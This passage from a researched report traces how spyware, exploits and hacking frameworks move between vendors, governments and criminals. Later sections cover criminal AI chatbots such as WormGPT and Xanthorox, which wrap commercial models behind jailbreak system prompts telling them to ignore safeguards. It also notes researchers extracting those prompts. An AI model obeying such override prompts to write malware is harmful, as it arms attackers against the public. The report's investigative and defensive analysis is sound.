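The sample is biased, however, toward people who were willing to talk. Moore and Mudge wrote their own histories, and Vincenzetti and Bekrar gave interviews. A firm that had successfully laundered a criminal's tool would not have publicized it, so the clean origins of four famous products are weak evidence of how often laundering happens among obscure ones.

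### What would prove a criminal origin

The best evidence would be rare features in the code, such as the same mistakes or secret keys, that a commercial product shares with an older criminal program. Citizen Lab's *Mapping Hacking Team's "Untraceable" Spyware* (2014) shows how much this kind of comparison can reveal. The University of Toronto researchers compared seven booby-trapped documents. Six had a creation time of exactly 10:39:00, on one of two consecutive days, which suggested that one program had made them all. Since one of the seven installed the remote-access tool SpyNet instead of Hacking Team's RCS, the researchers concluded that the documents came from an outside supplier that served Hacking Team's customers.

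Citizen Lab could not establish who the supplier was. A VUPEN researcher was publicly credited with finding one of the flaws, but somebody else could have found it independently or written the exploit. Many of the spyware's servers also returned a message with a distinctive typo, which matched a web server written by a Hacking Team employee. That web server was open source, so anyone could have been running it, and the researchers did not treat the typo as proof of a link to Hacking Team.

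A match between a criminal program and a commercial product also doesn't show which was copied from the other. An intruder published most of Hacking Team's source code in 2015, and criminals have had Cobalt Strike for years, so a criminal program that resembles either is more likely to be the copy. To show that the criminal program came first, investigators would need a criminal sample, a forum advertisement or a victim that they could reliably date to before the product's first sale.

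Company records could settle the matter more quickly. Moore warns anyone selling a software project that the buyer will ask where the source code came from, who else holds copyright in it and how the seller checked each contribution. If a company had bought a trojan from its criminal author, its records would show a payment and either some answer to those questions or a conspicuous failure to ask them. The intruder who published Hacking Team's code also released more than 400 gigabytes of its emails and files, which is as complete a look inside such a company as outsiders are likely to get. Kushner found invoices to repressive governments in the leak but reports no purchase of a criminal's tool.

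By these tests, Cyberspike is a better candidate for laundering than Hacking Team, VUPEN, Rapid7 or Strategic Cyber, because its commercial product reused a trojan that criminals already had. Whether the term fits would still depend on whether a criminal wrote the trojan or only used it, and whether the firm's customers could tell what they were buying.

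## Sale to governments only, and what leaked out

Hacking Team and VUPEN both defended their trade by saying they sold only to governments. The argument is that a dangerous tool does less harm when fewer people can buy it. That holds only if approved buyers use the tool as promised and no one else obtains it. Forensic researchers, courts and one very large leak have produced evidence on both conditions.

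### How the sellers say they choose customers

NSO Group, an Israeli company founded in 2010, makes Pegasus, the best-known commercial spyware. Pegasus runs on smartphones and copies their contents. In its *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2023* (2023), NSO says it licenses Pegasus only to the intelligence and law-enforcement agencies of sovereign states. It gives each sale an initial risk rating, does due diligence on the customer, assigns a final rating, takes steps to reduce the risk and requires internal approval, then reviews again at renewal. An export authority must also license the sale. The software licence caps the number of phones a customer may infect in a given period, and the customer has to enter each phone number, so NSO compares Pegasus to a traditional wiretap.

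According to NSO Group, every government customer must also agree to use Pegasus only against crime and terrorism and to report any misuse immediately. The company can suspend or end the service if a customer breaks those terms, and says it has done so. In its *NSO Transparency Report*, the company said it had refused more than $300 million in sales on human-rights grounds. It also named the export authorities of Israel, Bulgaria and Cyprus as a further check.

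NSO says it does not operate Pegasus and cannot see in real time whom its customers investigate. WhatsApp, which sued NSO over attacks on its users, disputes that the company's role is so small. NSO's power to cut off a customer therefore works mostly after the misuse has happened. Someone has to suspect their phone is infected, find a laboratory to test it, and persuade NSO to act on the result, and Pegasus is designed to go unnoticed. NSO wrote that reports of misuse fell significantly in 2022 and 2023 and credited its compliance work, but reports would also fall if infections became harder to find.

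Since then NSO has disclosed less. Its January 2026 transparency report omitted the numbers of customers refused or dropped, which earlier reports had included, and did not say how many customers it has, according to The Record's *Spyware maker is hijacking diplomatic efforts to limit commercial hacking*. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NSO Group did not respond to investor guide on high risk technologies* (2026) reports that NSO also answered none of the due-diligence questions investors might want to ask.

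Intellexa, the group of companies behind the Predator spyware, has published much less about its customers. Its website described the group as based and regulated in the European Union, which suggested that regulators had done the vetting. In December 2025 Amnesty International's Security Lab published internal company material, including a training video in which Intellexa staff appeared to connect remotely to a customer's live Predator system. If Amnesty has read the video correctly, Intellexa could have seen whom its customers were targeting but did not stop them.

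Britain and France consulted the industry for a code of practice and heard from 27 companies. Panagiotopoulos, drawing on a summary of the responses, reports that customer vetting varied with a firm's size, maturity and commitment. In a briefing for investors, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025) described the usual assurances, such as that a firm sells only to democracies or has no access to users' data, as "reputational cover, not risk controls".

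### What researchers found on the phones

Spyware is hard to hide completely from someone who can examine the phone. Researchers at Amnesty and Citizen Lab copy a phone's logs and databases, then look for process names, crash records and web addresses they have already seen on other infected phones. Amnesty published its method in July 2021, and Citizen Lab reviewed it independently.

In July 2021 Amnesty reported on 67 phones, chosen from a leaked list of about 50,000 numbers that journalists believed were of interest to NSO's customers. It found traces of Pegasus, NSO's spyware, on 37 of them, 23 with successful infections and 14 with signs of an attempt. NSO denied that the list had anything to do with its customers. Because Amnesty chose phones it expected to have been targeted, the proportion doesn't measure how often customers misuse Pegasus in general. The findings do establish that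 some customers used it against journalists and activists.

In January 2022 Citizen Lab and the digital-rights group Access Now reported infections on the phones of 35 journalists and members of civil society in El Salvador. Citizen Lab had also found Pegasus and Predator running at the same time on the phone of Ayman Nour, an exiled Egyptian opposition politician, and concluded that two different governments had put them there. In February 2025 Amnesty found that two Serbian journalists had been targeted with Pegasus. The Record reported that this was the third time in two years that Amnesty had documented the use of Pegasus against civil society in Serbia, so such use continued after the improvements NSO described in 2023.

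Forensic work usually identifies the spyware and the victim, but only sometimes the government responsible. It also doesn't capture lawful uses. NSO says its customers have prevented terrorist attacks, caught paedophiles and saved thousands of lives, but that secrecy prevents it from publishing the evidence. The same product may well have been used for both abuse and legitimate investigations. Without knowing the total number of targets, nobody outside NSO and its customers can work out what share were legitimate.

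A rule that only governments may buy keeps out criminals, but it still allows sales to governments that no independent judge can restrain. Recorded Future's *From Pegasus to Pall Mall* reports that 63% of the countries seen using commercial surveillance tools have no independent court or oversight body able to restrain them. Export licensing did not solve this problem. Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at Access Now, told The Record that Israel had approved sales of Pegasus to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Azerbaijan, Serbia and Rwanda.

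### A customer list nobody meant to publish

The leak of Hacking Team's files in July 2015 gave researchers a rare chance to compare a vendor's screening claims with its accounts. The company's published policy was to review customers before each sale and not to deal with governments that the United Nations, the European Union, the United States or NATO had blacklisted. In 2014, Citizen Lab had traced chains of servers used by the company's spyware, RCS, and named 21 governments that it suspected of using the spyware, including Sudan, Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and Uzbekistan.

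The leaked customer records confirmed much of that list. They included Sudan, although the UN had an arms embargo on the Darfur region. When a UN panel asked about Sudan, the company replied in January 2015 that it had no current business relations there. An internal company list marked both Sudan and Russia as "not officially supported".

Ethiopia's case shows how the power to cut off a customer worked in practice. In March 2015 Citizen Lab reported a new attempt to infect the computers of Ethiopian journalists in the United States. Hacking Team suspended the Ethiopian agency's account, but its emails show that staff were soon discussing a new contract with the agency, worth several hundred thousand dollars, that included closer training and supervision.

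A suspension that ends in an offer of training is better than nothing, but the person who decides whether to end a contract works for the firm that would lose the money. The public learned of Hacking Team's decision only because somebody broke into its systems. The leak covers one company at one time, and NSO may be stricter, but NSO's assurances read much like Hacking Team's and no outsider can check them in the same way.

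### Counting buyers, sellers and zero-days

Nobody keeps a register of this trade, and the figures in circulation count rather different things.

Britain's NCSC put the number of buying countries at about 100 in April 2026, up from 80 in 2023, according to SOFX's *NCSC CEO Warns “Cybersecurity Naivety” Must End* (2026). The 2023 figure covered purchases over ten years, as IET's *Proliferation of hackers for hire risks UK cyber security agency says* explains, so a state that bought one product and never renewed counted the same as one with several running contracts. The agency says in its *Cyber proliferation threat conference* that its assessments draw on all sources, presumably including secret ones. It has not named the countries, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the rise came from new buyers and how much from better intelligence.

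The usual figure for sellers is 435 "entities" in 42 countries, but only 49 of those were spyware vendors. The rest were subsidiaries, suppliers, partners, holding companies, investors and 179 individuals. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, compiled the list from public records, and the council's 2025 update added about 130 entities. Recorded Future thinks 435 was a fraction of the whole, since freelance researchers and small suppliers leave few public traces. It adds that most of the firms operate from India, Israel and Italy.

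Google's count of zero-days is the most carefully explained. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) combined Google's own investigations with reliable public reporting and counted 90 flaws that attackers exploited in 2025 before a fix was public. For the first time since Google began counting, it attributed more zero-days to commercial surveillance vendors than to traditional state espionage groups. Google could attribute only 42 of the 90, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026). Of those, 18 were definitely or probably the work of vendors, while state espionage groups accounted for 15 and financially motivated criminals for nine.

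Vendors account for 43% of the attributed zero-days but only 20% of all of them. Decipher's *Google* (2026) gives 42 as the total that Google tracked, which makes the vendors' share look about twice as large as the evidence supports. Vendors are linked to three more flaws than state groups are, and 48 flaws have no known user.

The counting method may also inflate the vendors' total. Charrier and colleagues count flaws, not attacks, and several of the exploit chains found in 2025 used three or more flaws to get into one device. Vendors concentrate on phones and browsers, where long chains are common. But vendors have also become better at hiding their operations, so Google probably misses some of their work. The 18 flaws include use by the vendors' customers, who are mostly states, so the figure shows how much state hacking now relies on purchased tools, not that companies have taken over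 from governments.

### From Hacking Team's archive to the criminal kits

Even a government that never misuses its hacking tools can lose one, or buy one from a company that loses it. Such leaks reverse laundering by putting legitimate tools in the hands of unauthorized users.

Hacking Team's leaked archive included working exploits. One used a flaw, unknown to Adobe, in its Flash Player, the browser add-on that then played much of the web's video. The intruder released the archive on 5 July 2015. On 7 July the security firm Trend Micro reported that the operators of Angler and Nuclear, two popular criminal exploit kits, had already added the exploit. An independent researcher known as Kafeine found it in a third kit, Neutrino. Adobe released a fix on 8 July. Within days, kit operators had started using a second Flash flaw from the archive before Adobe could fix it.

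Hacking Team's customers had used such exploits on chosen targets, one at a time. Criminals' exploit kits attacked anyone who visited a malicious or compromised website with an out-of-date Flash Player. No patch was available for the first two days, so every Flash user was vulnerable. The criminals needed very little skill because Hacking Team's developers had already written and documented the exploits.

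The same publicity made the exploits nearly worthless to professionals, because Adobe could fix the flaws as soon as it saw them. A public leak does a lot of harm quickly, but the harm tails off as people update their machines. A leak that stays secret, as the next one did for about three years, can do harm for much longer.

### The manager who sold Trenchant's exploits

Trenchant has far fewer customers than NSO, selling zero-day exploits only to the US government and select allies. It belongs to the American defence contractor L3Harris, which formed it from two Australian firms it bought in 2018. Trenchant kept its sensitive code on a network with no internet connection, but its general manager, Peter Williams, stole the code. Williams had worked for Australia's signals-intelligence agency before joining the business, so he would have passed almost any background check.

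Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer* reconstructs the scheme from court records. Starting in 2022, Williams copied code onto a portable drive in Washington and Sydney, moved it to a personal computer and removed anything that pointed to him or his employer. He then sold it, as "John Taylor", to Operation Zero, a broker in St Petersburg that openly advertises exploits to customers including the Russian government. He signed a separate contract for each tool, the first worth about $240,000. In a contract from December 2023, the broker promised $2 million, in line with a bounty it had advertised publicly. The broker usually agreed to pay part of the price up front and the rest if the code kept working, and in one case Williams agreed to provide at least three months of support at $10,000 a month.

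The support clause matters because exploits stop working as the software they attack changes. Williams, who understood the code and still had access to the next version, was offering maintenance.

Trenchant learned in October 2024 that a foreign broker was selling part of one of its products. It opened an inquiry and put Williams in charge of the employee who ran it. The inquiry found no break-in, only that a former employee had improperly connected an isolated device to the internet. Williams told another worker that he was under suspicion, and that worker lost his job but says he stole nothing. In June 2025 Williams signed one more contract, for $500,000, and days later met the FBI to talk about the theft. He confessed when agents confronted him that August.

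In February 2026 a federal judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison for stealing trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. He admitted taking eight components and costing his employer $35 million, and he had to forfeit $1.3 million, a house and a collection of watches. The US attorney said that the tools would have given Russia access to millions of devices. The defence argued that Williams had sold only those he thought least likely to cause harm, as Zetter reported in *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*. The court heard the victims' statements in secret, so the public cannot determine which side was right.

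Operation Zero resold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user", according to the US Treasury, quoted in MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero*. Williams discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to the Russians, but he kept selling. The Treasury also sanctioned Oleg Kucherov, a suspected member of the Trickbot ransomware gang, whom it accused of helping Operation Zero's owner. No public evidence shows that the gang received any of Trenchant's code, but Kucherov's suspected membership links a known criminal group to a broker that held exploits meant for allied intelligence agencies.

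Williams did to Trenchant's exploits most of what a launderer would do to a criminal's. Only the starting point was respectable.

### Coruna, from a few chosen phones to thousands

Investigators know who took Trenchant's code and how. They don't know how Coruna, an exploit kit for iPhones, spread, but Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces it through three sets of users in a single year.

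In February 2025 Google captured part of a chain of iPhone exploits that a customer of an unnamed surveillance company was using. The exploits were delivered by a framework that ran in the browser, identified the iPhone's model and software version, and chose an exploit to match. That summer Google saw the same framework on many hacked Ukrainian websites, from shops to suppliers of industrial equipment, where a suspected Russian espionage group was using it on selected visitors from one region. At the end of the year it appeared on a very large set of fake Chinese finance and gambling sites, where a criminal group in China was using it to attack any iPhone that visited, regardless of location.

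Google recovered the whole kit from these scam sites. The criminals had once deployed the debugging version, which revealed the developers' internal names, including what was probably their name for the kit, Coruna. It contained 23 exploits in five complete chains, for iPhones running iOS 13 to 17.2.1. Whoever holds such exploits can choose what to install with them. The spies' and the criminals' kits delivered the same exploits, but the criminals' program searched for cryptocurrency wallets, bank details and the backup phrases that people keep in their notes.

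The mobile-security firm iVerify estimated that the attack reached at least 42,000 devices, according to CyberScoop's *Possible U.S.-developed exploits linked to first known ‘mass’ iOS attack* (2026). That's small compared with outbreaks on ordinary computers, but attackers seldom hit so many iPhones.

The kit's origin is less certain. iVerify said it had some evidence of a leaked US government framework, and its co-founder Rocky Cole thought the jokes and remarks in the code sounded like those of American defence contractors. Google noted only that the comments were in native English. Kaspersky (2026), the Russian security firm, later compared the code itself with that of Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign that had infected the iPhones of dozens of its employees. The Russian government blames the United States for that campaign. Kaspersky had previously said that shared flaws were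 not enough to show a shared author. After studying the programs, it became confident that the same author wrote the central exploits in both, and that Coruna was a maintained successor of the older framework.

This is good evidence about the code but weak evidence about who owned it. Kaspersky was a victim of the earlier campaign, but its comparison rests on details of the code that other specialists can check, such as a test for the exact iOS version in which Apple fixed the flaws Kaspersky had reported. Neither those details nor an American sense of humour identifies the agency or contractor that paid the developers. The NSA declined to comment on the Russian accusation. CyberScoop noted that the news came a week after Williams's sentencing, but reported no evidence that his stolen code was part of Coruna.

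If the kit did begin with a government, the surveillance company's customer was only the first user that Google saw. Google says it is unclear how the kit spread, but suggests there is an active market for "second hand" zero-day exploits. The evidence fits the kit having been sold, stolen or copied from an attack.

Coruna is also the best evidence that restricting buyers achieves something. The newest iPhone software it could attack dated from December 2023, and Apple had fixed the most recent entry point in January 2024. By the time the criminals were using the kit, nearly two years later, anybody who had kept their phone up to date was safe from it. Few people had the exploits while they were still zero-days. That delay protected many iPhone users, though the reason was less anyone's ethics than money, since the price of a zero-day collapses once too many people use it. But Google warns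 that several groups have now learned the kit's more advanced techniques, which they can apply to flaws that Apple has yet to find.

### Cracked copies of Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike leaked as a finished product. Criminals download pirated and unlicensed copies, mostly older versions, from illegal marketplaces, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*. These copies give them the same console for controlling hijacked machines that a bank's testers use. In 2021 attackers used a cracked copy against Ireland's public health service, and Microsoft says they had taken over more than 80% of its IT system by the time they demanded a ransom. Microsoft also says criminals used such copies to try to infect roughly 1.5 million devices over two years.

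In 2023 Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, which helps healthcare organisations share information about attacks, began a joint campaign against cracked copies of Cobalt Strike. Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* (2025) reports that the number seen in use fell by 80% over the next two years. In that time the partners seized more than 200 web domains and redirected their traffic. In July 2024 police in several countries joined them in Operation Morpheus, which reported 690 internet addresses to hosting companies in 27 countries and got 593 of them taken down. By 2025 the average server stayed up for less than a week after detection in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide.

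Fortra attributes the fall to these takedowns, repeated notices to hosting companies, and changes that make new versions harder to crack. It doesn't mention customer vetting, which the product had from its early years. Vetting could hardly have caused the fall, because the criminals never applied for a licence. It probably reduces the number of new copies that leak, but it can't recall the old copies that criminals were already using.

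Takedowns could disrupt the old copies because Cobalt Strike controls infected machines from a server that the criminal has to put on the internet, and the hosting company can switch that server off. The criminal still has the software but must rent another server and start again.

The 80% fall is Fortra's own figure, and the company benefits from good news about its product. The figure is based on unauthorised copies observed in use, so it would miss any that criminals had learned to hide better, and it doesn't measure how many attackers moved to competing frameworks. Even so, a fall that large, with hundreds of servers removed over the same period, is the best reported result against a leaked hacking tool.

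### One direction or a circulation

Hacking tools don't always pass from governments and their suppliers to criminals, the pattern the cases above seem to show. Recorded Future describes Russian state hackers attacking Mongolian government websites with exploits that Intellexa and NSO had used earlier, so some code goes from commercial vendors to a rival state without passing through criminals. Charrier and colleagues found that in the summer of 2025 several groups were exploiting the same previously unknown flaw in the file-compression program WinRAR. One overlapped with Evil Corp, a Russian crime gang, and another appeared to belong to a Russian group that does both crime and espionage. It is unclear how they all learned of the flaw, but it was not used first by spies and only later by criminals.

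Code also flows into the licensed market. Hacking Team's leaked emails show that it bought Flash exploits from a freelance Russian researcher for tens of thousands of dollars. Nobody has shown that he was a criminal, but an independent seller like him can choose between a vendor in Milan, a broker in St Petersburg and the company whose software is at fault. Brokers move code both into and out of the licensed market. Operation Zero bought from an employee of an American contractor and sold to the Russian government and others, all under written contract.

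Nobody has documented a complete loop, in which a criminal group's exploit enters a licensed product, leaks and returns to criminals. Finished tools have so far moved mainly outward, from Hacking Team, Trenchant and the maker of Cobalt Strike to people those companies never approved, while single exploits and the people who write them move in several directions. This difference may partly reflect which transfers are easier to detect. Criminals attack thousands of people, and Google or Kaspersky will examine some of the victims' phones. A vendor that buys an exploit from a criminal does so once and in private, and both have strong reasons to keep quiet.

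## Criminal chatbots and uncensored models sold to security teams

Exploits and trojans can pass between criminals and companies because each one is a finished program that works for whoever has it. But most sellers of criminal chatbots don't have the model their product runs on, which limits what they could sell legally.

### What the forums sold in 2023

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), whose title is short for malicious applications of large language models, was the first systematic study of the trade. The Indiana University team used AI-related keywords to collect 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums, covering the year after ChatGPT's release. Only 25 of them advertised a criminal AI service, and these came from 11 sellers and promoted 14 services. The first, for CodeGPT, appeared in April 2023 on Hackforums, where Huddleston and Grubbs had advertised their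 trojans.

The researchers also found 198 chatbots built for the same purposes on Poe and FlowGPT, two ordinary websites where anyone can publish a chatbot. Most of the 212 malicious applications in the study are therefore public projects, not businesses.

Subscriptions to the commercial services cost up to $199 a month, while one seller of conventional malware charged $399 for a worm. The team bought seven of the 14 services and got two more as free samples. It also paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but received nothing. DarkBERT's seller became suspicious when the researchers asked what the product could do, and refused to sell. Cisco Talos had a similar experience with FraudGPT.

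The researchers identified the underlying model, or found a strong clue to it, for seven of the services by reading the source code or watching the network traffic.

| Service | Price in 2023 | Model underneath | Working in March 2024? |
|---|---|---|---|
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | OpenAI's GPT‑3.5 | Yes |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | OpenAI's GPT‑3.5 | No, website closed |
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | Probably GPT‑3.5 | No, website closed |
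| Evil-GPT | $10 | OpenAI's Davinci-003 | No, model retired |
| WolfGPT | $150 | OpenAI's Davinci-002 | No, model retired |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | Davinci-003, according to its seller | No, model retired |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | An uncensored version of Meta's Llama 2 | Yes |

Six of the seven apparently depended on models that OpenAI ran on its own computers. Their sellers either used a jailbreak (a prompt that makes a model ignore its safeguards) or chose an older model that refused fewer requests. OpenAI put three of them out of business in January 2024 by retiring two old models. FreedomGPT, whose model anybody could download, was still running two months later.

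DarkGPT and EscapeGPT did write malicious code that compiled and got past the antivirus engines on VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many such engines at once. But their ability to do this came from OpenAI's models, and the sellers had added little except a way around the models' refusals.

### WormGPT and the people who borrowed its name

WormGPT, the best-known of the 2023 services, was also one of the few with its own model. Its creator announced it on Hackforums in March 2023 and released it in June. According to *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025), he built it on GPT-J, a fairly small open-weight model that the research group EleutherAI published in 2021. He said he fine-tuned it on data about malware. Subscriptions generally cost €60 to €100 a month, and a private installation cost about €5,000.

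On 8 August 2023 Brian Krebs published the name of WormGPT's creator, and the service closed the same day. Its makers blamed the publicity. Lin and colleagues traced 84 payments, worth $28,325, to WormGPT's two cryptocurrency addresses. The last arrived on 12 September, five weeks after the closure. The researchers had paid and received nothing, so some of the other customers probably had the same experience.

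Other sellers kept using the name. Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, got access to two new WormGPTs advertised on BreachForums, one in October 2024 and the other in February 2025. Both ran as chatbots on Telegram, where the older one's channel had about 7,500 members. He used his own jailbreaks to make each chatbot reveal its system prompt, the instructions an operator places before every conversation.

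The newer chatbot was a wrapper around xAI's model Grok, with a system prompt instructing it to ignore its safeguards. The older one ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. Its leaked system prompt mentioned Mixtral by name, and the chatbot gave technical details that matched Mixtral's design. A chatbot's statements about itself are weak evidence because models often get their own names wrong, but the leaked prompt makes the identification fairly secure.

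This difference determines who can shut the services down. Simonovich told The Record that xAI could in theory recognise the system prompt and cancel the keys that give the operator access to Grok, though he expected the operator to keep trying to get around such blocks. Mistral cannot cut off a copy of Mixtral running on somebody else's server.

A third successor, which the security researchers at Unit 42 call WormGPT 4, went on sale around the end of September 2025 for $50 a month, $175 a year or $220 for life. When the researchers asked it for a script to lock every PDF on a Windows computer, it produced a working one, along with a ransom note. Its developers won't say whether they tuned a model or jailbroke one. The price list suggests they jailbroke one, since it tops out at $220 and includes access to the full source code, and few people would sell a model so cheaply if it had cost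 much to train.

Unit 42 calls WormGPT 4 and a free rival, KawaiiGPT, purpose-built malicious models. *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, by Trend Micro's Ciancaglini and Sancho, instead describes KawaiiGPT as a wrapper that passes requests to commercial models, including DeepSeek and Google's Gemini. Trend Micro's account is more credible because it is more specific and Unit 42 did not vouch for the maker's claim to have built a custom model.

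### Xanthorox

Xanthorox is the most useful case for the question of laundering because its seller already uses the language of the lawful market. He first announced it on a private Telegram channel in October 2024 and advertised it on darknet forums the following February, yet he insists that he made it for ethical hacking, penetration testing and security research. He has a public website, instructional videos and terms of service that forbid unlawful harm to companies. He also claimed that he ran his own models on his own servers and did not depend on OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Access costs $300 a month, or $2,500 a year for the advanced package, and customers can pay for the basic subscription only in cryptocurrency.

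Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo tested Xanthorox for Trend Micro and reported the results in *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*. The chatbot wrote clean, well-explained malicious code on request, but it could not browse the internet and had no information about fairly recent vulnerabilities. They easily got its system prompt by asking for it. Much of the prompt consisted of instructions to disregard rules and play a flirtatious female character.

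The researchers wondered why someone who ran his own model would need to jailbreak it. Uncensored models are free to download, and an operator who controls the weights can train the refusals away. The chatbot's answers pointed to a version of Gemini, which runs only on Google's computers. The researchers passed their findings to Google, which confirmed that Xanthorox had been accessing its models in violation of its policy. Google's confirmation is much better evidence than a chatbot's answers about itself. It doesn't rule out the service using other models too, and the researchers thought the operator might well switch between several.

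Xanthorox's seller therefore hid the product's origin, as a launderer does, but that origin was respectable. Criminal customers worry that a large American company might read their requests, so a private, homemade model sounds safer to them than Gemini.

By the end of 2025 Ciancaglini and Sancho could find no home-grown criminal model running on criminal infrastructure. The usual business was what they call jailbreak-as-a-service. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) describes much the same market six months later, with many short-lived brands and few original models. It adds that criminals also trade stolen accounts and access keys for ordinary AI services. A criminal with a company's account can use the real model at the company's expense and may also find confidential files in the account.

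### What the seller of a wrapper owns

If the owner of a service like Xanthorox wanted to leave crime and sell it to banks' security teams, all he would have to sell is a website, a list of customers who paid in cryptocurrency, a notorious name and a prompt. Moore warns that buyers ask where the code came from. To answer honestly, the seller would have to say that Google owns the model and has forbidden him to use it.

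The prompt isn't worth much either. It works only until the developer changes the model or its safeguards, and lawful customers don't need it. A security firm can open its own account with Google or OpenAI and apply for vetted access if ordinary refusals get in the way. Hacking Team wrote RCS itself, so its customers could not get it from an earlier supplier, but a wrapper's customers can usually go directly to the model's developer and get a better product.

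A seller who tunes an open-weight model is in a stronger position. The creator of the first WormGPT and the seller of the Mixtral version could, in principle, give a buyer a file of weights that would keep working whatever EleutherAI or Mistral did. But most of what the file can do comes from the original model, which the buyer could download for free. The seller adds only the further training and the examples used for it. Those might be worth paying for if they were good, and a lawful firm did buy something similar in 2024, though not from a criminal.

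Ciancaglini and Sancho judged that none of the uncensored models people could run themselves matched a fine-tuned Gemini. At the end of 2025, a criminal seller therefore had to choose between a stronger model that someone else could switch off and a weaker one that his customers could get without him. That would change if open models caught up.

Skill at getting round a model's safeguards does transfer easily to security work, because AI companies and their customers need it to test their own systems. If someone with that skill took a job with a security firm, that would be professionalisation, but they would not bring the wrapper with them.

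### Cyberspike's suite and Villager

The closest case to laundering involves a trojan, and the AI came later. Changchun Anshanyuan Technology, which is listed in China as a developer of AI and other software, registered the Cyberspike domain in November 2023. Regalado and Rousseau (2025), in *Cyberspike Villager*, found no website for the company and few signs of ordinary business. But archived copies of Cyberspike's site show that it offered a suite, also called Cyberspike, for trial or purchase. The suite was for red teams, testers who imitate attackers with the client's consent.

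The two researchers, from the AI-security firm Straiker, installed a version from December 2023. Its plugins let the user see and control another person's desktop, record keystrokes, take over a webcam and break into accounts on the chat service Discord. A tester might need the desktop and keystroke plugins, but a client is unlikely to want the Discord one.

A similarity search then connected the whole suite to version 1.0.7 of AsyncRAT, a trojan that its author put on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2019 and that attackers have used heavily since. Regalado and Rousseau compared three components in detail and concluded that Cyberspike had used the same files. Their published comparison covers format, programming language, size and purpose. Exact digital fingerprints would have been stronger evidence, but so many similarities across a whole suite are unlikely to be coincidence. Cyberspike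 also added plugins for other well-known hacking tools, including Mimikatz, which extracts passwords from Windows.

The dates also show who copied whom, since AsyncRAT was public four years before the Cyberspike suite existed.

The suite meets most of the definition of laundering. It had a new seller (a registered company) and a new label (red-team software), but its capabilities were the trojan's. Cyberspike sold the suite under its own name, and the researchers had to take it apart to find AsyncRAT, so the origin was at least not obvious to a buyer. The researchers did not report whether any small print credited AsyncRAT.

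The case has two weaknesses. First, no evidence identifies any customer, and without lawful customers the tool has been relabeled without gaining a new market. The suite's login server had stopped responding by the time the researchers tried it, so the business may have been short-lived. Second, AsyncRAT was a public download, and the criminal use that made it notorious doesn't prove that a criminal wrote it. The case therefore qualifies only if crime was AsyncRAT's main use before 2023. Its popularity among attackers makes that likely, though nobody has counted its other users.

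Cyberspike released Villager, a separate program, on 23 July 2025 on the Python Package Index, the standard public library of add-ons for the programming language Python. A user types a goal in plain language, such as finding and exploiting a website's weaknesses. A model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek breaks the goal into steps, and Villager carries them out with the testing tools in Kali Linux, a free operating system for security work. If a step fails, the model makes a new plan.

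Villager's author, a former member of a Chinese team that enters hacking competitions, wrote a new program around a lawful company's model and a widely used set of testing tools, so Villager is not a laundered criminal tool. It runs its tools in temporary workspaces that delete themselves, along with their activity logs, after 24 hours. Disposable workspaces are normal in engineering, but deleting the logs looks odd in a product for testers, because a client who pays for a test generally wants a record of it.

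Regalado and Rousseau counted 10,030 downloads in the first two months, and Infosecurity Magazine soon reported nearly 11,000. These figures are a poor measure of how many people use Villager, because they include repeat downloads and can include automated ones. During the investigation, the researchers saw a little over 200 downloads every three days, about a third of the average rate since release. A burst followed by a decline is at least as consistent with early curiosity, or automatic copying of a new package, as with growing use.

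Straiker calls Villager a successor to Cobalt Strike and expects criminals to adopt it in the same way. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak, and Straiker sells protection against attacks of this kind. The researchers cite the tool's presence on VirusTotal as a sign of active use, but anybody can upload a file there, including another researcher. Criminals would not need cracked copies of Villager, because Cyberspike released it to everyone, whereas Strategic Cyber vetted Cobalt Strike's buyers.

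### WhiteRabbitNeo and Deep Hat

WhiteRabbitNeo went on sale to security teams without ever having been a criminal product. Migel Tissera published the first version in December 2023. It belongs to a family of models built on Meta's Llama 2 and tuned to advise on both attack and defence. Williams's *Kindo, the pioneering AI Access Security Broker (AIASB), has acquired WhiteRabbitNeo* reproduces an announcement in which Tissera argued that somebody had to build an AI for offensive security and that it was "best to do it in public", since openness would bring accountability to what people usually regard as a dark art.

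Ron Williams runs Kindo, an American company whose software lets businesses control how their staff use AI models. He had been head of security at three technology companies. Williams first talked to Tissera about a licence, then bought the project. Kindo announced the purchase in July 2024, along with $20.6 million of new investment, according to SiliconANGLE's *Kindo raises $20.6M to secure enterprise AI management* (2024). Tissera agreed to keep training the models and became an adviser.

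Kindo added oversight to models that the community could still chat with for free. Paying customers could control who used the models and had a record of what the AI had produced, when and for whom. These controls would help an employer investigate a rogue tester, but they do nothing about a stranger who downloaded the weights.

A launch notice on Product Hunt, a site where companies present new products, openly promoted the model as "uncensored" and aimed it at security and software teams that mainstream AI had neglected. Its listed uses included secure configuration, penetration testing and "malware crafting". Penetration testers do write malware, because they need programs that a client's defences haven't seen before, but a forum seller might have used the same phrase for other reasons.

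After buying the project, Kindo renamed the model Deep Hat in 2025. The model's capability was the same at the time of sale, and its customers changed only in part, since security people had used it from the start. Kindo openly announced whom it had bought the project from, promised to look after the community, and kept the founder's name in view. A buyer could find the model's history in minutes.

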